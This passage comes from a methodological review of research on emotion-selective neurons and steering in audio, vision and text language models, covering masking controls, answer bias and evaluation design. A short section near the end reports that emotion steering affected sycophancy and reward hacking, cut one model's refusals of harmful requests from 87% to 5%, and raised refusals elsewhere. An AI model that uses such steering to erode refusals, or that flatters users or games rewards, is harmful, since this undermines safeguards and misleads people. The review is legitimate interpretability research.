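ConAct comes from *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, which asked models multiple-choice questions about pictures from 25 cultural groups. The paper also tested a version of LAPE with the minimum firing rate that the emotion studies leave out or do not state. It still found no specific effect for LAPE in Qwen2.5-VL, where masking raised accuracy by 0.56 points on the cultures the masks targeted and by 0.61 on the others. The missing threshold may therefore not be the main reason for LAPE's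 weak results on speech. However, as its last step, this version ranks the remaining candidates by how often they fire, which brings back some of LAP's bias toward generally active neurons.

The culture study also reports the flip rate, which is the share of answers that a mask changes. LAP masks in Qwen2.5-VL changed 17% of the answers but raised accuracy by only about a point. Even a random mask changed 4.66% of the answers while lowering accuracy by 0.19 points. The LAP masks that look harmless in Kimi-Audio might also have changed many answers, with gains and losses cancelling out. Flip rates for the emotion masks would show whether they did.

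### Mask size and number of examples

In the speech study, masks smaller than 0.5% clearly affected the emotion they targeted. The size of the mask mattered more than the number of clips used for selection, and effects levelled off quickly as Zhao and colleagues added correctly answered clips. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, a follow-up study of 12 languages, reports that effects level off at about 50 clips per emotion.

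This helps when an emotion is rare, and it means noise in the selection is probably not what limits the effects. But a stable mask may still depend on features of one collection of clips, such as its microphones or acting style, and using more clips from the same collection would not reveal this.

### Transfer to other recordings and languages

Zhao and colleagues selected ConAct masks for Qwen2.5-Omni on one speech collection and tested them on another. In all six directions, masks tended to hurt the matching emotion most, though the strength varied, and some masks transferred better in one direction than in reverse. This pattern suggests that the selected neurons do not respond only to features of one collection, such as the studio sound of *Friends*, which is absent from podcasts.

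The multilingual study reports results for a similar test, with one speech collection per language. This table shows the average self-cross gaps for Kimi-Audio. The researchers did not use German or Persian to select any mask.

| Mask selected on | English | Mandarin | German | Persian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −13.17 | −10.87 | −9.94 | −21.22 |
| Mandarin | −10.27 | −11.40 | −12.57 | −19.68 |
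| Moroccan Arabic | −2.10 | −2.40 | −2.80 | −1.99 |
| Eight languages combined | −13.97 | −14.00 | −17.73 | −28.48 |

The English mask has a wider gap in Persian than in English, probably because Kimi-Audio recognises 70% of the Persian clips and only 47% of the English ones, so its accuracy can fall further in Persian. The Arabic mask is weak in every language. Its gap is only −6.51 on Arabic itself, where the English mask reaches −16.00, so the weakness comes from the neurons selected from the Arabic clips and not from the Arabic test. The combined mask uses neurons with high scores across eight languages, after subtracting a small penalty for disagreement between the languages. It is the best mask for Kimi-Audio on average, but it barely outperforms the English mask in Qwen2.5-Omni.

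Masks from different languages share few neurons, though far more than chance would produce. The overlap between two masks, as a share of all the neurons in either, was mostly below 0.10, so two masks of equal size had less than about 18% of their neurons in common. Since the English and Mandarin masks work almost equally well on each other's clips, rather different sets of neurons can have similar effects. A successful mask therefore does not identify a unique set of anger neurons. It may contain a sample from a much larger group, or a few shared neurons may cause most of the effect. Masking the shared neurons and the remaining ones separately would distinguish these possibilities.

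### Moving masks between voices and faces

In the August study, Zhao and colleagues used ConAct masks on Gemma-4-12B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni, which accept both sound and images. The models classified podcast clips and AffectNet photographs of faces as anger, fear, happiness, sadness or neutral, with 150 clips and 300 photographs per category. The researchers first tested each mask on the kind of input used to select it. Masks selected from faces lowered Gemma's accuracy on the masked emotion by 25.80 points, while random masks lowered its accuracy on faces by 0.28 points.

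The researchers then applied masks selected using voices while the model processed faces, and masks selected using faces while it processed voices. Each cell shows the change for the mask's own emotion, followed by the average change for the other emotions.

| Model | Faces, masks from faces | Faces, masks from voices | Voices, masks from voices | Voices, masks from faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | −25.80 / +2.53 | −18.07 / +0.86 | −14.94 / +1.36 | −8.54 / +0.83 |
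| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −10.33 / +0.83 | −5.33 / −0.27 | −5.34 / +1.66 | −4.14 / +0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | −10.40 / +0.25 | −7.20 / −0.73 | −11.73 / +1.74 | −7.33 / +1.10 |

The transferred masks kept between half and almost four fifths of the effect on their own emotion. This is stronger evidence than the same result would be on the kind of input the masks came from. An anger mask selected from voices might contain neurons that respond to shouting, swear words or the noise of a particular recording. Photographs contain none of these, so such neurons could not explain why the mask also makes the model worse at recognising angry faces. Similarly, neurons that respond to lowered eyebrows in photographs could not explain a mask's effect on podcast recordings.

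Face masks and voice masks overlap only slightly, but usually more for matching emotions than for different ones. ConAct does not guarantee this result, because it limits a neuron to one emotion only within each kind of input, so the same neuron could be assigned to anger for voices and happiness for faces. As with the languages, nobody has tested whether the shared neurons alone account for the transferred effect.

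The transfer makes explanations based on sound or image details much less plausible. Answer bias could still explain it, because both tasks offer the same answers.

### Weak results for "neutral"

"Neutral" transferred least reliably of all the categories between speech collections, and its masks had less targeted effects on faces. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model may recognise a neutral face by suppressing evidence for other emotions rather than by activating a pattern specific to neutral faces. In that case, there may be few neurons specific to "neutral".

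A simpler explanation, from the multilingual study, is that some models answer "neutral" by default. MiniCPM-o-4.5 correctly labelled 98.67% of the neutral English clips, but only 20.67% of the happy, 14.00% of the angry, 2.67% of the sad and 1.33% of the fearful clips. Masking neurons that respond to neutral voices cannot do much to change an answer that the model gives to almost every clip.

These figures average 27.47%, exactly the unmasked accuracy that the August study reports for the same model on the same podcast collection, so both studies apparently used the same clips. MiniCPM answers so few fearful clips correctly that a fear mask can hardly lower its accuracy on fear. Such a mask is also hard to build. The August study describes selecting neurons from 100 correctly answered clips per emotion, but the collection has only 1,943 fearful clips. At a success rate of 1.33%, the clips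 not reserved for testing would yield about 24 correct answers. MiniCPM's fear mask for speech was therefore probably built from far fewer examples than planned, which the average over five emotions does not show.

### Changes in overall accuracy

The published tables allow a rough check for answer bias. Both studies test the same number of clips or photographs for every emotion, so a mask's effect on overall accuracy is the average of the five cells in its row. With the average self-effect $S$ and the average cross-effect $C$, the mean change in overall accuracy is

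$$\Delta = \frac{S + 4C}{5}$$

If a mask lowered accuracy on its own emotion by 10 points and changed nothing else, overall accuracy would fall by 2 points. If the mask only made the model redistribute its answers among the emotions, gains on the other emotions could offset the loss, and overall accuracy might barely change. The table gives $S$, $C$ and $\Delta$ for ConAct masks tested on the kind of input they were derived from.

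| Test | Ablation: $S$ / $C$ | Ablation: $\Delta$ | Steering: $S$ / $C$ | Steering: $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, speech (January) | −13.50 / +1.75 | −1.30 | +2.73 / −0.60 | +0.07 |
| Kimi-Audio, speech (January) | −11.65 / +0.44 | −1.98 | +1.94 / −0.39 | +0.08 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, speech (January) | −14.63 / +0.70 | −2.37 | +3.35 / −0.72 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-4-12B, faces | −25.80 / +2.53 | −3.14 | +16.46 / −4.55 | −0.35 |
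| MiniCPM-o-4.5, faces | −10.33 / +0.83 | −1.40 | +4.07 / −0.73 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, faces | −10.40 / +0.25 | −1.88 | +3.00 / −0.88 | −0.10 |
| Gemma-4-12B, speech (August) | −14.94 / +1.36 | −1.90 | +10.53 / −1.74 | +0.71 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, speech (August) | −5.34 / +1.66 | +0.26 | +3.86 / −0.80 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, speech (August) | −11.73 / +1.74 | −0.95 | +3.74 / −0.86 | +0.06 |

The steering value for Kimi-Audio is probably too high, apparently because the figure for one collection lacks a minus sign. The gap printed beside the value implies a cross-effect of −0.84, not −0.39. With that correction, overall accuracy falls by about 0.3 points.

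Steering hardly changes overall accuracy in any model. For every 100 photographs of each emotion, steering Gemma produced about 16 more correct answers on the target emotion and 18 fewer on the other four combined. One would expect this if strengthening the neurons mainly moves answers towards the target. The gain on the target emotion also makes steering look more effective than it is, because the experimenter uses the correct answer to choose which neurons to strengthen, such as the anger neurons for angry clips.

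The speech study includes three kinds of steering that don't have this advantage. One strengthens the neurons for all five emotions at once, which should improve recognition if these neurons carry useful evidence that the model normally underweights. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the gates, average accuracy over the three collections rose by 1.0 point in Audio Flamingo 3 and 0.3 in Qwen2.5-Omni, but fell by 3.2 in Kimi-Audio. A gentler version gives the largest boost to the emotion whose neurons are already most active on the clip. At the same strength setting, it raised average accuracy by 0.9 points in Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.7 in Audio Flamingo 3, and lowered it by 0.1 in Kimi-Audio.

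The third method runs the model once, then runs it again with the neurons for the emotion it answered strengthened. If anger neurons only pushed the model towards "anger", the second run would repeat the first answer and accuracy would stay the same. With doubled gates, accuracy stayed within 0.7 points in Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3. In Kimi-Audio, it fell from 64.6% to 60.6% on IEMOCAP, compared with 63.4% for random neurons. Some answers that were correct in the first run must have changed, so strengthening these neurons does more in Kimi-Audio than promote one label. The researchers suggest that this method may reinforce early mistakes, but repeating a mistake would not lower accuracy.

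Ablation lowers overall accuracy in eight of the nine tests, but gains on other emotions offset part of the loss. In the January study, Qwen2.5-Omni lost 13.5 correct answers per 100 clips of the masked emotion and gained 7, about half as many, on the other four emotions combined. Gemma regained 39% of its loss on faces, and Kimi-Audio regained only 15% of its loss on speech.

Summed over the five masks, MiniCPM-o-4.5 on speech lost about 27 points on the masks' own emotions and gained about 33 on the others. Neutral clips can account for at most about 5 of those 33, because accuracy on them was already 98.67%. The rest must be gains on emotional clips, and the neutral mask is a likely source. If it makes the model less inclined to answer "neutral", the model will correctly label some of the many emotional clips that it called neutral without the mask. The self-cross gap of −7.00 therefore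 involves no overall loss of recognition.

These percentages don't measure how much of an effect is answer bias. A very strong bias can also lower overall accuracy. Suppose a model answers "anger" for 80 of 100 angry clips and for 40 clips of other emotions. If a mask stops it from ever choosing "anger", it loses 80 correct answers and gains at most 40, even though it may still tell the clips apart just as well. Conversely, a mask that removes real but unreliable evidence of anger may also prevent some false alarms. The calculation works well for identifying cases where nothing was lost overall, but it can't show that a net loss came from impaired recognition.

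### What confusion matrices would add

A confusion matrix, which lists how often the model gives each answer for each true emotion, would separate these cases much better. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains such matrices for several unmasked models, including Qwen2.5-Omni. In one test, speakers read emotionally neutral sentences such as "Kids are talking by the door" in different tones of voice. Given only the audio, Qwen2.5-Omni labelled 38% of the angry clips "anger" and 48% "neutral". It also labelled 12% of surprised clips, 9% of disgusted clips and a smaller share of each of the other five categories "anger".

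These false alarms limit the effect of answer bias. A mask that only made this model avoid "anger" could raise accuracy on surprise by at most 12 points. The false-alarm rate averages 5.7% over the seven other categories. If a mask reduced the hit rate from 38% to 25% purely by shifting the criterion, false alarms would fall to about 2.6% and the sensitivity $d'$ would stay at 1.27. If a second mask reduced the hit rate by the same amount but left false alarms at 5.7%, $d'$ would fall to 0.90. Both masks have a self-effect of −13 points, and the difference between them is visible only in how often the model answers "anger" on other clips.

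The matrices would also show which wrong answers the masked models give. If the models mostly call angry clips "neutral", they may have stopped detecting emotion in the voice. Calling them "sad" would suggest that the models still detect an unpleasant emotion but can't tell which one. Zhao and colleagues already have the models' answers, since they used them to calculate accuracy.

### Late layers and the choice of an answer

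In the August study, the selected neurons were rare in early layers and more common in middle and later ones, where a model may already be choosing an answer. Zhao and colleagues reject a purely verbal explanation, citing the shuffled options, the letter answers and the transfer between voices and faces.

This reply convincingly addresses the possibility that neurons promote the word "anger" as output, but not the possibility that they favour anger as a choice. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied how language models answer multiple-choice questions. Immediately after the last option, they could read the winning option from the models' internal activity, but they could read its letter only closer to the answer. They conclude that models first choose the content and then find its letter. Shuffling separates anger from any particular letter, but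 a neuron could still bias the earlier choice of content.

The August study's method of counting firings gives some support to the researchers' view. It leaves out tokens that belong only to the instructions, so neurons should qualify mainly through their activity while the model processes the clip or picture. A neuron active only when the model chooses its answer would rarely qualify. But a neuron can respond to an angry voice and later also make the answer "anger" more likely, and the mask switches it off at every token. Masking the neurons only on the clip's tokens in one run, and only on later tokens in another, would show which of these roles matters for accuracy.

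Changing the answer options would be another way to test the explanation. In the culture study, the options were things like names of sweets, not names of cultures, so a model could not lose accuracy just by avoiding one culture's label. The ConAct masks still lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 5.52 points on the culture they targeted and only 0.64 on the others. The difference was much smaller in LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral, where accuracy fell by 1.39 and 0.63 points. A similar test for emotions could ask what an angry speaker is likely to do next, with options that don't name any emotion. If anger masks selected on the labelling task also lowered accuracy on this test, a bias against the label would not be enough to explain their effect.

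### The missing non-emotional tasks

Neither study tests its masked models on anything except emotion recognition. Each mask has little effect on the recognition of other emotions, so general damage is unlikely. But the anger mask might also impair the perception of loudness, and the sadness mask might impair the perception of slow speech. The transfer to faces is evidence against this being the full explanation, but the transferred masks have smaller effects, and abilities specific to sound may account for some of the difference.

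The researchers could ask the masked model to transcribe the same clips or to choose which of five speakers is loudest. For photographs, they could ask about the person's approximate age or whether the person wears glasses. These questions would require few new recordings or images, and the answers would indicate whether an anger mask affects only the recognition of anger or also the perception of features it relies on.

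## Interventions on emotional expression

Answers in a recognition test are right or wrong, but a model that has to express anger produces free text or speech, and someone has to judge how angry it sounds. The intervention can also affect fluency and content, which can influence that judgment. For example, a reply may sound angrier because the model has begun to swear at random, and a voice may sound happier because the model has changed the sentence it was supposed to repeat.

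The prompt also affects what each intervention tests. If it asks for an angry reply, ablating the masked neurons tests whether the model uses them to comply. If it mentions no emotion, steering the neurons tests whether they can make the model express anger.

### Ablating expression neurons in two text models

Wang and colleagues built their 480 event descriptions from eight everyday themes, each with 20 scenarios that have a good, a neutral and a bad outcome. In one scenario, a manager receives a weekly report and praises it, notes it or wants it redone. The model had to express a given emotion in a reply of at most two sentences. The researchers then ranked the neurons in every layer by their contribution to each emotion's direction, as described earlier.

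The researchers tested the neurons on separate events. The emotion score is the projection of the residual stream onto the emotion's direction, aggregated over layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing the top two to four neurons in each of the 28 layers lowered the score sharply, and the researchers report that larger masks, up to 128 neurons per layer, had little further effect.

They describe the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, but their figures for that model show no levelling off. The table averages the changes in score over the six emotions. "Enhancement" means using a prompt with no emotion in it and shifting the neurons' activations by the typical difference between the target emotion and the average of all six.

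| Neurons per layer | Zeroing, selected | Zeroing, random | Enhancement, selected | Enhancement, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −143 | −0.3 | +51 | +0.1 |
| 8 | −298 | −0.8 | +102 | +0.2 |
| 32 | −472 | −3 | +173 | +0.7 |
| 128 | −632 | −10 | +235 | +2 |
| 512 | −807 | −42 | +278 | +8 |

Each doubling of the mask size lowered the score by another 70 to 100 units. The top-ranked neurons have the largest individual effects, but the top two per layer account for less than a fifth of the drop at a mask size of 512.

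### Why the score falls by construction

The gap between selected and random neurons looks like overwhelming evidence, but most of it may follow from the way the researchers chose the neurons. In a single layer, the score is $s_e = h \cdot d_e$, where $h$ is the residual stream and $d_e$ the emotion's direction. Neuron $i$ adds its contribution $c_{i,e}$ to this score. Zeroing a set $S$ therefore changes the score by

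$$\Delta s_e = -\sum_{i \in S} c_{i,e} + \text{reactions of later layers}$$

Since $S$ contains the neurons with the largest average contributions, the first term is, on average, about as negative as it can be for a set of that size. The same would happen with a direction that has nothing to do with emotion. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons whose average contributions to an arbitrary direction are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The 100 largest contributions average about 2.7, so zeroing those neurons lowers the projection by about 267. Zeroing 100 random neurons typically changes it by 10 or less. The comparison with random neurons confirms that the ranking worked, but not that the direction controls what the model writes.

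Summing the scores over many layers makes the numbers even larger. Masking a neuron in layer 10 also removes its contribution from the residual stream in layers 11 to 28, unless later layers restore it. The emotion directions barely change across the later layers, so the sum counts much of the same loss repeatedly.

Testing on new events solves a different problem, the double dipping discussed earlier, by showing that the neurons' contributions are not specific to the events used for selection. But a neuron's output vector is the same for every text, so if its activation is also similar on new events, removing it lowers the projection there too. Deriving a second direction from the new events would not help much either, because a stable direction would be nearly the same.

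The drop is somewhat informative, because later layers could have made up for the missing contributions and evidently did not do so fully. But the experiment needs an outcome that was not used to choose the neurons, such as a judge's rating of the text or the probability of a fixed angry reply compared with a fixed calm one.

Such an outcome can contradict the selection of neurons. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) reports that zeroing 50 neurons its method had linked to literary style raised the style score from 0.793 to 0.997. Scoring by projection is nonetheless common. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) uses the change in projection on the target emotion as one of its measures of steering, alongside the point at which the model's behaviour flips.

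Filling in the whole matrix with projections would not solve the problem, because the anger mask would look specific even if it made every reply equally flat. The method subtracts the mean of the six directions from each one, so they sum to zero before scaling. If their lengths are similar, the six scores of any internal state also sum to roughly zero. A drop of 10 on anger then comes with a total rise of about 10 on the other five emotions, or 2 each on average, which makes the self-cross gap about −12.

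### Judging the text instead

In their final experiment, Wang and colleagues combined neurons and attention heads into an "emotion circuit" for each emotion, with a budget of ten components per attention or feed-forward block, or 560 in all. They enhanced each circuit while Llama-3.2-3B replied to events without any emotional instruction. They then used a language model as a judge, giving it each reply and the name of the target emotion. It classified 99.65% of replies as matching the emotion in style.

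The published percentages imply 2,880 replies and ten failures, nine of them for anger. On the same test set, instructing the model to reply in the emotion succeeded about 99% of the time, and steering with whole directions about 91%. The judged replies are much better evidence than the projections, because a judge of the text does not see the direction. However, the intervention used neurons and heads together, so the result does not show that the neurons alone are sufficient.

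This experiment also lacks the ablations' controls. The paper compares the circuits with prompting and steering, but not with the same number of random components or with the circuits for other emotions. The judge considered only the target emotion, so an agitated reply might have counted as angry, disgusted or surprised, depending on which emotion the judge was asked about. Asking the judge about all six emotions for every reply would give a full matrix of target emotions against judged emotions without generating new text.

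The judge probably did not accept almost every reply, because in Qwen2.5-7B the circuits succeeded in only 66% of cases on average, even at twice the strength. Success ranged from 18% for anger to 100% for disgust. It also depended on whether the event had a good or bad outcome. Qwen's replies matched anger in 7.5% of cases after good outcomes and 39% after bad ones, and matched happiness in 100% and 60%, respectively. Some of the successes may therefore be due as much to the event as to the circuit. In Llama, the type of outcome made almost no difference.

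Qwen also allows a rough comparison between projections and judged text. With eight enhanced neurons per layer, the projection rose most for surprise, disgust and happiness, which were also the three emotions that the circuits produced most reliably. This suggests that the projection tracks expressed emotion to some extent. But it rose only modestly less for anger (79) than for happiness (121), while the circuits succeeded in 18% of cases for anger and 87% for happiness. A substantial rise in the anger score can evidently leave most replies without an angry tone.

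The attention-head results show another weakness of the projection. Zeroing one selected head per layer in Qwen lowered the score by 107 on average, but zeroing one random head per layer lowered it by 129. With ten heads per layer, the score fell by 463 for selected heads and 358 for random ones. Much of the effect of removing heads is therefore general damage. Masking random neurons had little effect in comparison, but it also changes far less of what the layer adds along the emotion's direction.

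### Steering emotion in generated speech

Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, applied the matrix design to expression. The models receive a neutral recording of a sentence and must repeat the words in a happy, angry, sad or surprised voice. The researchers selected neurons using recordings from six of the ten English speakers and reserved two other speakers for testing, along with sentences they had not used for selection.

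To find the neurons, the researchers kept only attempts that a speech emotion classifier labelled with the target emotion and whose wording differed from the original text by at most 15% of words. They then applied the same four firing-based selectors as in the recognition studies, took the top 0.5% of neurons, and doubled those neurons' gates while the model generated speech.

Two models labelled the results automatically. The first, emotion2vec+large, works mainly from the sound, while Qwen3-Omni-30B, a language model, also uses the meaning of the words. The researchers measured content by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the original sentence. They estimated naturalness with an automatic score from 1 to 5.

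The table shows changes in percentage points for Qwen2.5-Omni. Where a cell has two values, the first comes from emotion2vec+large and the second from Qwen3-Omni.

| Mask | Own emotion | Other emotions | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.52 / +0.01 | | +3.54 |
| LAP | −2.15 / +0.04 | −1.89 / +0.07 | −0.06 |
| LAPE | +1.82 / +1.07 | +2.21 / +1.83 | +15.70 |
| MAD | +2.62 / +2.82 | +0.81 / +0.05 | +5.22 |
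| ConAct | +4.27 / +3.60 | +0.34 / −0.05 | +10.65 |
| ConAct, clips chosen by people | +3.15 / +2.92 | +0.62 / +0.11 | +5.56 |

According to both judges, the ConAct masks have a small but specific effect. Without a mask, one judge detected the target emotion in 25.1% of the clips and the other in 11.9%. In Kimi-Audio, the two judges measured different effects (+1.19 and +7.65 points), and in MiniCPM-o 4.5 the masks did almost nothing. LAPE again had no specific effect, although this version excludes neurons that rarely fire for any emotion.

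A recognition experiment would have no equivalent of the word-error column. ConAct had a larger effect on emotion than MAD but did twice as much damage to content. Naturalness hardly changed, so the model still spoke clearly but said something different. Masks built from clips that people had judged successful did half as much damage and kept most of the effect.

The sound-based judge seems to have both helped choose the clips used for selection and scored the result. Neurons that produce speech this judge labels sad would therefore be selected and then score well, whether or not people would hear that speech as sad. The second judge and the masks based on human judgements make this a less likely explanation for the overall effect. The result for anger is more doubtful because, without a mask, emotion2vec+large classified only 0.13% of Qwen2.5-Omni's attempts as angry. At that rate, the 1,200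 recordings set aside for selection would yield about two successful angry clips, far short of the intended 50. The paper does not report how many clips each mask is based on.

### A wider gap with the wrong words

Increasing the strength of the ConAct masks shows why the self-cross gap is not enough for expression:

| Strength α | Own emotion | Self-cross gap | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
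| 0.3 | +0.78 / +0.37 | +0.30 / +0.45 | +0.33 |
| 0.5 | +2.00 / +1.13 | +2.11 / +1.36 | +1.67 |
| 1.0 | +4.27 / +3.60 | +3.93 / +3.65 | +10.65 |
| 2.0 | +8.89 / +20.67 | +9.02 / +20.64 | +184.65 |

The gap is widest at α = 2, when the word error rate reaches 204%. A rate this far above 100% means the model must have added many words. The gain is much larger on the judge that understands words than on the one that works mainly from sound, which would fit the model talking about being happy or angry instead of changing its voice. Transcripts of these clips would show whether it did.

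Comparing masks that do similar damage to content is fairer than comparing them at the same strength. At α = 0.5, ConAct raised the target emotion by 2.00 and 1.13 points and word errors by 1.67. The random mask at α = 1 caused more word errors but raised the target emotion by only 0.52 and 0.01. General disruption therefore cannot explain ConAct's whole effect, although that effect is at most two points at α = 0.5.

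Zhao and colleagues also zeroed the ConAct neurons and report that the target emotion became less frequent in all four cases. This supports the steering result, but anger (0.13%) and surprise (2.67%) were already so rare by the first judge's count that they could hardly fall further.

In a blind listening test, 20 people compared clips with and without steering at α = 1 and chose the one that better matched a named emotion. They preferred the steered clip in 62% of comparisons and the original in 27%. People can therefore hear the change, but the test does not show that it is specific to the named emotion. A mask for the wrong emotion, or one made of random neurons, might also make a flat voice livelier. Including clips made with those masks would have tested this.

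The researchers calculated word errors from the text that the model produces alongside its speech, so they would miss any mismatch between that text and the audio. They also did not measure whether the voice still sounded like the same speaker. Their test on two new speakers measured only whether the masks work on unfamiliar voices. The masks worked for anger and, more weakly, for surprise, while the effect on sadness shrank and the effect on happiness almost disappeared.

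### Controls from work on whole directions

Many researchers steer emotion by adding a direction to the whole residual stream instead of changing selected neurons. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic did this with emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) reports that the directions influenced the model's preferences, its sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and its reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Nobody selects an emotion direction by looking at such behaviours, so measuring them is a good way to avoid circular scoring, and it extends the test beyond tone of voice.

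Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, measured both kinds of outcome in open models. They steered along two axes, from unpleasant to pleasant (valence) and from calm to excited (arousal). Two separate text-scoring tools showed that the tone changed as intended on 130 neutral prompts. On one tool's arousal scale of 1 to 5, steering towards excitement raised ratings by 0.50, with almost no change in pleasantness. Steering towards either end of the pleasantness axis also raised arousal, by 0.49 and 0.22, a side effect that a study measuring only the target would miss.

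The same steering changed how often the model refused requests. When the researchers increased arousal, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 87% to 5%. Reducing arousal made it refuse 86% of the prompts in another test, up from 20%. If an anger mask had effects like these, calling it a control for emotional expression would be misleading, even if every reply sounded angrier. Neuron studies could check for such effects by adding refusal and sycophancy to the columns of the matrix.

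Sun and colleagues compared the valence and arousal axes with nine random directions, three within the plane of the axes, three perpendicular to it and three unrestricted. All nine had little effect on behaviour. This is a useful range of controls, but the results for the three directions within the plane are puzzling. Any direction in the plane is a mixture of valence and arousal, so most of them should share some of arousal's strong effect.

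Another useful standard is to give control directions the same length as the emotion direction. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) uses two such controls, random directions and directions with no emotion component. Adding an emotion direction made the model more likely to choose that emotion, and subtracting it made the model less likely to do so. Neither control reproduced this pattern.

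For each text, Khan and colleagues removed a random set of dimensions and measured the squared length of the change relative to that of the original activation. They then removed just enough of the emotion dimensions to cause a change of equal size. In two Qwen models, removing emotion dimensions reduced accuracy at classifying the sentiment of tweets by 2.39 and 1.10 points more than removing random dimensions did. On film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points and were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

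Neuron studies could easily adopt this method. Suppose that zeroing the anger neurons causes a change in the residual stream whose squared length is 4% of the stream's, and that zeroing random neurons causes a change of 1%. Halving the anger neurons' activations instead of zeroing them also gives 1%, because halving the change divides its squared length by four. If this half-strength anger mask still reduces anger more than the random mask does, the size of the change in that layer cannot explain the difference.

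### A complete test of expression

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues have come closest to measuring a full set of outcomes, though they steered with whole directions rather than masking neurons. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), 190 people read texts steered towards six emotions at eight strengths, in random order. They rated each text for all six emotions and for comprehensibility, on scales from 0 to 7.

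Steering worked for five emotions. At the highest strength, the average rating for disgust rose from 0.75 to 4.86 and for anger from 0.91 to 3.10, while surprise did not increase. Participants also rated texts steered towards anger as more disgusted and sad. An automatic classifier detected even less anger in these texts, and its disgust score rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5. If the participants had rated only anger, steering would have looked more specific than it was. Comprehensibility began to fall at moderate strengths for most emotions.

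Steering can damage fluency much more for some emotions than for others. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who did not know the conditions agreed that steering had shifted the tone as intended. Text steered towards joy stayed fluent, but text steered towards anger turned into garbled profanity. A judge asked to rate only anger might give such text the highest score.

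Measuring how well steering preserves content requires a realistic baseline. In *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (Yong, Chang and colleagues, 2026), steering Qwen2.5-7B raised the target emotion's score in its replies, as rated by a language model, from 69.54 to 84.19 out of 100, while the replies' similarity to unsteered ones fell to 0.801. The paper's table gives unsteered replies a similarity of 1, the result of comparing a text with itself. But the model chose its words partly at random, so two unsteered replies to the same prompt would also differ, and only a drop below their similarity should be attributed to steering.

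For an anger mask, a complete test would measure these outcomes:

| Outcome | Measure | Expected result if the mask controls anger |
|---|---|---|
| Target emotion | Ratings of anger in every reply | Higher when steering, lower when ablating |
| Other emotions | Ratings of the other emotions in the same replies | Much smaller changes, except perhaps for close relatives such as disgust |
| Fluency | Ratings of comprehensibility, and of naturalness for speech | About the same as without a mask |
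| Content of text | Whether the reply still answers the prompt and keeps its facts | As similar to an unmasked reply as a second unmasked reply would be |
| Content of speech | Word errors in an independent transcript of the sound | No more than without a mask |
| Speaker | Similarity between the voice before and after | About the same as without a mask |

The experimenter should run each prompt without a mask, with the anger mask, with the masks for other emotions, and with a mask of random neurons that changes the residual stream by a similar amount. The experimenter should also test each mask at several strengths, to compare masks at the same level of fluency and content. Half of the prompts could ask for an angry reply and half could mention no emotion, which would show whether the neurons produce anger or only amplify it when the prompt asks for it.

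The judges should see the replies in random order, without knowing the mask or the intended emotion, and rate each reply on every emotion. Several people have to rate each reply. In the study by Diallo and colleagues, reliability for the five emotions that worked was 0.24 to 0.43 for a single rater and 0.71 to 0.87 for the average of ten. If steering makes the text visibly odd, the condition can't be completely hidden, because judges may guess that odd text is supposed to be emotional. Including replies made just as odd by intervening on random neurons would show how much anger judges see in damaged text alone.

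## Separating emotion from words, topic and valence

A mask that looks specific to anger may remove only the model's response to words or topics that accompany anger. It may also be removing the response to unpleasantness or intensity, since angry texts usually have both. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter needs texts in which words, topic, unpleasantness and intensity vary as independently of the emotion as possible.

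### Crossing emotions with topics and wording

Suppose 60% of the angry texts used to select neurons are about money, compared with 10% of the texts for every other emotion. A neuron fires on 50% of the tokens in texts about money and 10% of the tokens in other texts, whatever the emotion. Its firing probability is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34 for anger and 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14 for each other emotion. ConAct gives this neuron a margin of 0.20, so it could well enter the anger mask. If one sixth of the texts for every emotion were about money instead, its firing probability would be about 0.17 for every emotion and its margin would be zero.

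A crossed design therefore uses the same topics for every emotion. It can treat wording in the same way, by presenting each situation in four versions:

| | With an emotion word | Without an emotion word |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | The landlord kept my deposit. I was furious. | The landlord kept my deposit. I have called nine times. |
| Neutral | The landlord sent the deposit receipt. I put it inside a novel called *Furious*. | The landlord sent the deposit receipt. I put it inside a novel. |

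With 50 situations for each combination of four emotions and six topics, there are 1,200 situations and 4,800 texts, including 300 angry texts without emotion words. If a mask changes a fifth of the answers on these 300 texts, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points.

Language models can write texts in such numbers. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) uses 205,200 stories by Claude Sonnet 4.5, 12 for each combination of 100 topics and 171 emotions. For *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), another Claude model wrote 2,875 stories across 23 emotions and 25 topics, and was told not to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym. But a model may have its own stereotype of each emotion, and a mask could be specific to that stereotype. The source of the examples can matter a lot. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities,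 and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, emotion accounted for only 42 to 47% of the variance among one model's emotion vectors from several kinds of stimuli.

Now take an anger mask that researchers selected from ordinary texts, and test it on the crossed ones. Each explanation predicts a different result:

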